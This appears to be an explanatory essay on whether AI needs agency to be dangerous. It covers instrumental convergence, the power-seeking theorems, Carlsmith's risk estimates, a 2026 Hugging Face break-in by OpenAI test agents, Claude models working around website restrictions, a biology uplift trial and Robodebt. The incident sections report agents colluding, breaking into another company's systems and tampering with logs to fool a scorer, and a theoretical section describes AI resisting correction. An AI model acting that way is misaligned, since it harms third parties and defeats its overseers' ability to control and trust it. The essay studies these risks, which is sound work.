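# Does AI need agency to be dangerous? Tools, delegation and the gradual loss of human control

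## What do agency, tool and delegation mean?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where the gravest danger would come from. Some expect it from AI systems that act as agents, meaning they have goals and choose actions to reach them. Others expect it from people's readiness to delegate decisions to machines, whether or not the machines have goals. If agency is the source of the danger, developers could avoid most of it by building powerful AI that only answers questions. But if the source is delegation, such an AI could still pose that danger, because people might come to follow its answers in everything that matters.

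On the agency view, AI threatens humanity only if it pursues goals and resists correction. A capable system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off, and people who can switch it off become obstacles. A system with no preference among outcomes has no such reason. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defends a version of this view.

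On the delegation view, AI can be dangerous without agency, because people hand decisions to it when it is useful. A bank or an army lets a machine make a decision because the machine does it faster or more cheaply, and rivals do the same to keep up. The people who used to make the decision move on or lose the skill, until no one can step in, even though no machine tried to keep them out. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known account of it, by Kulveit and colleagues, in which all three drift away from what people want until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

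### The three parts of agency

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions a system can take, such as sending messages, moving money or firing a weapon. Under this definition, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but completely paralysed, has no affordances, however intelligent they are. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to acquire it and reason with it.

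Goal-directedness is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier usually does not, because the data alone determine its best answer, leaving no room for a preference. Suppose half of a batch of blurred photographs show cats, and the classifier must give each one a probability *q* of being a cat. The standard training method, log likelihood, scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The average score is ½ log *q* + ½ log(1 − *q*), which is highest at *q* = ½, the true frequency. If the developers instead give cats double weight, the best answer moves to *q* = ⅔, which is higher than the evidence supports. Bengio and colleagues count that bias as a preference, though a minimal one.

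Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may or may not be goal-directed. On this account, a model that has only learned to predict human text is not. Developers usually add goal-directedness afterwards by training the model to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. But even without this training, the model can be part of a goal-directed system. A program can put a goal into the model's input at every step, and the model then outputs what a person with that goal would probably have written. This creates an agent without changing the model. Bengio and colleagues hold that loss of human control requires all three parts, so they propose a powerful AI without goals.

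Agency can also be divided into more than three parts. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, including planning, learning and representing the surroundings, and treat each as a separate scale. A motion-sensitive light switch scores close to zero. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts itself when dust builds up scores low, but they see little reason to deny that it is a modest kind of agent.

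Others would deny that even the most advanced AI is an agent. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls it erroneous to think, as the historian Yuval Harari does, that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and reflects on what it does, and that machines at present do none of this. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, are also doubtful. They note that philosophers commonly explain an action by the beliefs and desires behind it, and that no one has shown that AI has such mental states.

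Much of this dispute is about the word "agency". A chess program can beat a person whether or not it wants to win. Whether a system selects actions for their results matters more to how dangerous it is than whether it has an inner life. Chai and Railton's point that people still set the final goals of most AI systems has more practical weight. A passenger names the destination, for example, and the driverless car works out the route and the manoeuvres. But calling AI a tool does not settle whether it is safe. Margaryan warns that people may become too dependent on AI as a tool, which is close to what the delegation view predicts.

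### Autonomy without goals, and goals without autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system does without human approval. A landmine has a lot of autonomy but no goals. Once a soldier has buried it, it explodes under whoever steps on it, even years later. A program that plans delivery routes has a goal, since it searches for the outcome it scores highest, but it has no autonomy if a dispatcher must approve every step.

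In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use software to illustrate the contrast between agency and autonomy. An AI that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with no one watching has low agency and high autonomy. An assistant that can browse the web and edit files but stops to consult its user has more agency and less autonomy. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can require even a very capable system to ask before each action.

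Some researchers don't separate agency from autonomy. Chai and Railton count autonomy as one of their seven dimensions of agency, and Mitchell and colleagues use "autonomous" and "agentic" almost interchangeably. A finding that risk grows with agency may therefore be about systems acting without approval and have little to do with their goals.

### Tools, delegation and control

A tool AI only supplies information or carries out a single instruction, and people decide what to do with the result. An agent AI receives a goal, then chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach it. *Trustworthy agents*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs to check with a person.

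Delegation means that a person hands a decision, or the power to act on it, to a machine. The machine does not have to be an agent. Someone who sets a thermostat, for example, has delegated the decision about when to turn on the boiler.

Control is the practical ability to see what a system is doing, stop it, correct it and do without it. The last matters because an off switch is of little use to people who cannot manage without the system. Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may stop them from achieving their goals.

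### One model in a control room

Power grid operators have to keep lines from overloading, because one overloaded line can set off a chain of failures that ends in a blackout. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools to reach a real control room. The model behind such a tool could stay the same while the tool's owners change what they let it do.

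At first the system advises the operator, as GridOptions does today. GridOptions proposes several plans for relieving congestion expected within the next 24 hours, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operator chooses one to carry out or rejects them all. If the tool breaks down, the operator works as before. GridOptions is a tool AI by the definitions above, although it is already weakly goal-directed, because it searches for plans that score well on grid security. Other projects are similarly cautious. For example, Argonne National Laboratory presents its language-model system GridMind as a co-pilot for operators.

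Next, the engineers connect the model to the switches, and it carries out a plan once the operator approves it. The operator is now a human in the loop, someone who must approve each action. The model itself is the same, but it has more agency because its affordances have grown. The operator can still refuse any plan, but they know only what the screen shows about it because they didn't make it themselves.

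Then the owners reverse the default. The model announces a plan and executes it two minutes later unless the operator objects, which makes the operator a human on the loop. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025) associates "in the loop" with active participation in the decision and "on the loop" with monitoring and supervision. The model's goals, affordances and intelligence are unchanged, and only its autonomy has risen. The operator can still stop any action if they notice it in time, but an operator who is away from the desk or overwhelmed by alarms now lets everything through, whereas before they would have held everything up.

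Finally, the model acts immediately and on its own. The operator can read the log, undo what is reversible, change the instructions, or shut the system down. Shutting it down is a real option only if someone can still run the grid by hand. Leyli-abadi and colleagues therefore require any fully AI-run mode to be able to fall back to lower levels of automation when faults occur, and would not let GridOptions do more than advise until it has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

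Ordinary users also move gradually from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks for approval of each action. New users switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for beginners. The data come from a single company and mostly from software work, where mistakes are usually easy to undo, so they are weak evidence of how a grid operator would behave.

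### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded levels of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. Mitchell and colleagues propose five levels for systems built on AI models, based on how much the model determines what the program does.

| Level | What the model does | What people still determine |
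|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Chooses between paths in the program | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a function and the inputs to it | Which functions the program runs |
| Multi-step agent | Decides which steps to take, in what order, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing |

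Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk to people rises with each level and that no one should build systems at the top level. They reviewed products and literature one value at a time (safety, privacy, accuracy and so on), so their conclusion is a reasoned forecast rather than a count of accidents.

The table does not grade systems by whether a person must approve their actions. The grid model could rank only as a multi-step agent and still run without supervision, choosing among switching operations that engineers had written in advance. Feng and colleagues instead grade the user's role, holding the model and its tools fixed. An operator does the planning, and the AI helps on request. A collaborator shares the work and can take it over at any time. A consultant can comment, pause the AI and ask for changes, but may have no means of taking over. An approver hears from the AI only in specified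 risky situations, and an observer can only watch. A regulator would want a description of an AI system to give its place on both scales.

### Three grades of danger

"Dangerous" can mean at least three things, and the title question may have a different answer for each.

Serious harm means death, injury or financial ruin on a limited scale. It clearly does not require agency, since a landmine can cause it, and so could a tool that gave an operator bad advice which, when followed, led to a blackout.

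A mass catastrophe kills a great many people or breaks systems that millions depend on, but the survivors can rebuild. Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The computers had no goals. They were dangerous because they were connected to people with enormous destructive power and very little time. No catastrophe followed, so the case shows how one could happen but not how likely it is.

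An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on loss of control because it could be this severe, and they treat its likelihood as a separate question, on which opinions vary. People repair the damage after ordinary disasters, so for the loss to be permanent, something would have to prevent the repair. An intelligent adversary could do that by foreseeing and blocking each attempt. On the delegation view, dependence could do it too, if people had lost the skills and institutions they would need to take their decisions back. It is therefore consistent to hold that AI needs no agency to kill people but does need it to cause an existential catastrophe.

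## Why would danger require an AI with goals?

The agency view rests on the claim that more power usually helps a system achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. A capable planner therefore has a reason to gain power and to stop people from taking it away. Power here means anything that helps with a wide range of goals, such as money, computing capacity, access to other systems or staying switched on. Researchers call this claim instrumental convergence, because planners with very different goals converge on the same means, and they call the behaviour it predicts power-seeking.

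### From a harmless goal to a conflict

Suppose a company tells an AI to make its pension fund as large as possible in thirty years. The AI compares plans by predicting where each one leads. A plan in which someone switches the AI off in the second year scores badly, because nothing may then be working towards the goal. A plan that gives it more capital or computers scores well. The AI can rank the plans this way without fearing death or enjoying power.

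A crude version of this has already appeared in an OpenAI experiment described in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders locked away ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could have used them to get in. It is unclear how much planning such simple systems did.

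An AI that wanted exactly what its owners wanted, including to be corrected, could have a lot of power without threatening them. So the argument also depends on the AI having the wrong goal. This can happen when developers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one boat-racing game, an AI rewarded for hitting markers along the course learned to go in circles hitting the same ones. It can also happen when the reward is good. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, an AI may learn to look for green arrows, and nobody will know until it is put in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

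When people notice that an AI's goal is faulty, they will want to fix it. But an AI that plans will judge the repair by its current goal, which the repair would make it less likely to achieve. That gives it a reason to prevent the repair, by force if it is strong enough and by concealment if it isn't. Bengio and colleagues add that a weaker AI could rationally make a deal with people and keep it for as long as it needed them. Deals between people tend to last when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, but a sufficiently capable AI might be sure that it would win.

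Carlsmith thinks this resistance separates AI from other dangerous technologies. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to avoid the clean-up. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to AI because they spread and adapt, but they don't plan. To show the difference, Carlsmith describes an AI that runs a power grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, cuts off one of two towns during certain storms. People could die, but the engineers would find the fault and correct it. The same AI would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or stopped the engineers from removing it.

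### Carlsmith's conditions and estimates

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists three conditions that a system must meet before this kind of danger arises.

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't meet this condition unless it chooses its words in order to bring something about.
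- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is broad enough to show what it would gain from power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans well, but its model covers only the Go board.

Carlsmith then broke the route to catastrophe into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

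| Claim | Probability, given the claims above | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that meet the three conditions | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
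| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. Neither figure deserves much weight today. Carlsmith called them unstable at the time, and found that optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%. Both also date from a time when Carlsmith judged that existing AI lacked some combination of planning and strategic awareness. The list is still useful for locating disagreements. For instance, someone who thinks developers will find it easy to train power-seeking out of their systems rejects the third claim but can accept all the others.

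The estimate leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on power-seeking, so it isn't an argument that agency is necessary. Carlsmith claims only that power-seeking is the most salient route to an existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people step in. With such a system, Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem in time. This assumes that people would still be able and willing to step in, which the delegation view disputes.

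### The claim that all three parts of agency are necessary

Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires all three parts of agency, so removing any one would be enough to deal with most kinds of this risk. A system without goals has no reason to resist correction, one without affordances has no means of resisting, and people can outmanoeuvre one that has little intelligence.

The claim covers only the dangers of rogue agents that preserve themselves, deceive people and escape control, and these naturally require an agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that an AI without goals could do damage in other ways. They warn, for example, that someone could use one to design a biological weapon.

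Of the three parts, goal-directedness is the one that developers could most plausibly remove from a powerful general-purpose AI. Intelligence is what makes the system worth having, and any system that people use has some affordances. Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner even if it can only answer questions, provided that it chooses its answers to promote an objective. Bengio and colleagues likewise accept that an AI confined to a sealed computer can still act on the world through the people who read its output.

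### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Instrumental convergence began as an informal argument. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved part of it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The philosopher David Thorstad explains and criticises their result in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the future, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its face value. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and it is optimal if no other rule earns a higher discounted total. They define the power of a state *s* as

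Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward an agent can earn starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns the future. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. So a state has high power if an agent in it could do well under many different goals.

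The proof works by counting. In a small example, an agent that cares only about where it ends up can either switch itself off or go through a door and choose between two rooms. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Switching off gets the top reward in two of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four, so going through the door is the best policy in two thirds of the assignments. With 99 rooms behind the door, it would be best in 99% of them.

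Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't otherwise reach, and the larger region's options include a relabelled copy of all the smaller region's options. For any set of rewards and any discount rate, at least as many ways of rearranging those rewards among the states favour the larger region as favour the smaller. These models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so optimal agents tend to avoid it.

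This does not show that a trained AI will resist shutdown. The theorem counts possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. Whether an AI resists depends on how training shapes its goals, which the model leaves out. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If the values Thorstad puts on the two outcomes were swapped, Thorstad would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most rearrangements of the values favour a crime, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one.

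Trained systems may not be optimal either. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that learned policies tend to seek power to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that changing a decision-maker's settings could redirect it towards other outcomes, as is true of any system that chooses by expected utility. But this result is also about most settings, and developers will not choose settings at random.

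Keeping options open also does not necessarily mean taking power from people. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open. But Gallow points out that disempowering humanity could close off options, since it might leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

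Thorstad's most interesting objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, which the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep in various ways. By the theorem, most rearrangements now favour going to Dreamland. If real agents would behave like this, developers could easily fix the problem by adding a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour. A defender can reply that money and computers, unlike sheep-counting, lead to outcomes that really differ. That seems right, but the reply depends on what agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to hold regardless.

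### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people should not fear a machine takeover. Carlsmith discusses a version of this argument in which humans may want power because evolution selected for it, and AI systems will not share that history. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly denies that intelligent agents must become conquerors, citing women as a counterexample.

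Carlsmith replies that the argument rests on power being useful for reaching goals, which is true for a planner with any history, and not on humans seeking power. Even if evolution gave humans a taste for power, a planner could arrive at the same behaviour by calculation. But he takes seriously a stronger form of the objection, which is that evolution was not aimed at producing creatures that don't seek power, whereas developers can try to build such an AI, and it may turn out not to be very hard.

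Limiting an AI to short-term goals might also make it less dangerous. An AI whose goals extend only an hour ahead has little reason to pursue a ten-year plan, or to behave well now to gain trust it can exploit later. Carlsmith agrees that short horizons would probably help, but doubts that developers will stick to them. People want AI to run factories and manage experiments over months and years. Training on tasks with many steps may also produce longer-term goals by itself. The horizon needed for safety also depends on how much the system can do in that time, so a horizon that is safe for one model might not be safe for its successor.

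An AI might also pursue a faulty goal without considering plans that involve seizing power. Training could instil this habit. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but delicate, because the AI would have to understand that power would help and still consistently ignore it as an option.

Thorstad's more basic objection is that instrumental convergence conflates three claims. The first, which few people doubt, is that power would help agents with many different goals. The second is that many agents will therefore pursue power. The third is much stronger, and the argument for catastrophe requires it: that they will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. An AI with slightly faulty goals, such as one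 that overvalues people drinking green tea, might show the same restraint.

Carlsmith partly anticipated this. Most people don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the road to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People hold back partly out of conscience and partly because others are about as strong as they are and can punish them, whereas a far more capable AI's restraint would have to come from conscience.

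Thorstad thinks today's language models give some grounds for hope here. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. Thorstad also points out that the standard examples of AI learning the wrong goal come from very simple systems. Carlsmith answers that an AI could understand what people want and describe good behaviour accurately, but still pursue something else. In July 2026, a month after Thorstad's paper appeared, there was a chance to see how much moral understanding restrained more capable systems.

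### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through a cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private database records and repositories. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

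The agents had the mundane goal of passing the test, and many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that OpenAI at first said the agents broke in to steal the solutions. METR came to a different view after examining the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to learn about or reach the scoring program, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Two-thirds also showed an interest in credentials or infrastructure that the whole group could use. An AI made these classifications, and METR did not have time to check them in detail.

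This fits instrumental convergence quite well. The agents sought allies, credentials and access to another company's computers as means to a passing score, although nobody had told them to. They did so even though their goal extended only to the end of a test. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another held back from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a handful considered alerting a human, and none did.

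In other respects the agents didn't behave as the theory predicts. Several sacrificed their own runs, and any chance of passing, to gather information for the group, which is odd for systems that supposedly converge on self-preservation. Some reasoned that they would fail anyway, so they had little to lose. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined in hoping to find something useful. That looks more like a habit of collecting resources, perhaps one that training had rewarded, than careful planning. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence can't settle whether it was habit or planning.

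The agents also showed little sign of resisting human control. They put great effort into tampering with the records of their actions, but METR found that they did this to fool the scoring program and only rarely reasoned about hiding from people. When Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, some of those still running noted that they had lost access, and one decided to wait for it to return. However, METR's investigation stopped at that date, and agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems afterwards. On Carlsmith's list, the incident is a small instance of unintended power-seeking by AI, but METR describes nothing close to a trillion dollars of damage or lasting disempowerment.

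### Anthropic's incidents and METR's review

Other companies' models have behaved this way too, not just OpenAI's. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes how its Claude models had acted in unintended ways on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. A planner that treats restrictions as obstacles might come to treat an off switch in the same way, but getting past a restriction on a website is very different from resisting shutdown. Anthropic called the impact minimal and was able to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations because it still controlled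 what its models could access.

How worrying such behaviour is depends on what else the models can do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises a later Anthropic risk report, dated August 2026. That report treats misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as one of three possible sources of catastrophe, and Anthropic judged the risk from it to be low as of July.

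METR reviewed that judgement in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the models are safe for now mostly because they fall short of the first of Carlsmith's conditions, advanced capability, and that protection will weaken as developers make them more capable.

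## Can an AI with no goals of its own cause a catastrophe?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a goal, even if it was only to pass a test. An AI with no goals of its own could still contribute to a catastrophe in at least three ways. A person could supply the goal. An automatic process could repeat the same error across a whole population before anyone stopped it, or a system could increase some measure, such as profit, while nothing in it represented the harm this caused.

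### When a person supplies the goal

In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent AI's only goal is to make paperclips. It plans well and understands that power would help it make more of them, so it ends up turning all available matter, including people, into paperclips.

In a modified version of Bostrom's scenario, the AI is still brilliant at any production problem it is given, but it doesn't plan or understand what it would gain from power, so it fails two of Carlsmith's three conditions. Left alone, it does nothing alarming. Then a person who wants power gets hold of it, works out a plan and gives the AI the steps one at a time. This person makes the difficult judgements along the way, hides the operation from the authorities and runs more copies of the AI as the plan succeeds. As in Bostrom's version, nearly everyone ends up dead or powerless,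 but here this person and perhaps a few allies are in charge.

Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, is a modest precedent. It was sophisticated and destructive, but people had chosen the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the attack over years.

One objection is that the modified story still contains an agent. The person supplies the planning and awareness, the machine supplies the capability, and together they meet all of Carlsmith's conditions. So the story seems to confirm that catastrophe requires agency.

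The reply is that it matters a great deal whether the agency belongs to a person or to the AI. Preventing misuse takes policing, treaties and limits on who can use a model, whereas preventing an AI from acquiring bad goals is a technical problem about training. A person directing a machine has to send it instructions, move money and obtain equipment, which investigators can look for, while an AI's planning may happen entirely inside the model. The number of decisions a person can make in a day also limits how many systems they can direct, but autonomous AIs don't have this limit.

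The objection seems right about the thought experiment, which does need an agent somewhere. But it doesn't show that developers could avoid most of the danger by building AI without goals, because the person using the AI would still have goals. A criminal would want an AI that never resists its user. However, two of the three differences make misuse easier to stop than a rogue AI. The authorities have a better chance if people can detect the plot and it can't grow faster than its leader can manage.

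A second objection is that all this is true of any dangerous technology. Defenders of the argument answer that a nuclear weapon can only destroy, whereas one AI system might help with research, hacking and persuasion, and that copying software costs almost nothing. They also used to say that misuse would come first, because very capable tools would exist well before capable agents. That prediction looks weaker now that developers routinely release their best models as agents.

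### Testing the worry in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are the usual example of what a malicious person might do with a tool AI. A lack of practical skill has been one obstacle to making them, and an AI that answers questions might remove it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with novices in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

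The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no teacher. They attempted five tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many completed the three central ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

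Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get through more steps before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

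This result is only partly reassuring. The researchers chose the trial's size expecting about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. So few succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the tasks into one project, none of which participants had to do. Finally, the trial tested beginners. A trained biologist might gain more from a model, because they can tell when its advice is wrong and ask a better question.

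The models in the trial are also out of date. In September 2026, in its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic treated that model as reaching the lower of two risk thresholds, for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. A company's decision to treat a model as dangerous is weaker evidence than a trial, and in the trial, models with excellent scores on biology tests were not much help to beginners in the lab. Still, Anthropic, which developed some of the models in the trial, now takes the risk from its newer ones seriously enough to apply the lower threshold, and people can use these models simply by asking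 questions.

### An error repeated hundreds of thousands of times

A machine can also cause large-scale harm that nobody wants. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments.

In Australia, each fortnight's welfare payment depends on the earnings the recipient reports for that fortnight, while the tax office holds a figure for the whole year. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the reported earnings. If the average was higher, the system could infer an overpayment.

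Suppose a student earns $13,000 in the first half of the year and claims no benefits. In the second half, the student has no work, claims benefits and truthfully reports an income of zero. The system spreads the $13,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, which gives $500 a fortnight. If, in round numbers, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of $150 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student is billed $1,950 despite owing nothing.

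A person could avoid the bill by proving what they had actually earned, sometimes up to five years earlier. If they didn't reply, or couldn't explain the discrepancy, the averaged figure stood. Staff had previously examined each file and could ask employers for details before deciding that a person owed money. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, which reproduces passages from the public inquiry, officials had been reviewing about 20,000 files for each year. The new scheme was to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, or nearly 290,000 for each, with as little human involvement as possible.

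The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court. Some already had little money. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

This lasted more than four years, which is harder to explain because anyone who had done casual work could have seen the flaw. In 2014, the department responsible for welfare policy received legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Yet the 2015 proposal to ministers did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". A pilot then suggested that about 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The Royal Commission found that managers measured success by the number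 of reviews completed and the money saved, and that their own staff's warnings did not reach the minister's briefings.

The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and the government paused it in January 2017. That April the Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government departments, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, so the government restarted it. The scheme stopped only after the government's own Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law.

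When the Federal Court approved a first settlement in 2021, the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to think of it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. Later evidence weakened that view. The Royal Commission found dishonesty and collusion, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials engaged in corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled colleagues preparing the submission to ministers, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigation cleared four other people and concluded there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prosecute the two officials.

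Robodebt was not AI. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of a rigid set of business rules that would stay the same until people changed them. The system had no goals, learned nothing and could not have resisted anyone. But officials who had promised savings concealed its faults from the people who could have stopped it, which had some of the effect that an AI's own resistance would have had. Many other people noticed the faults, and correcting them still took years. This counts against the agency view, which holds that a faulty system without goals is comparatively safe because people will notice the fault and correct it.

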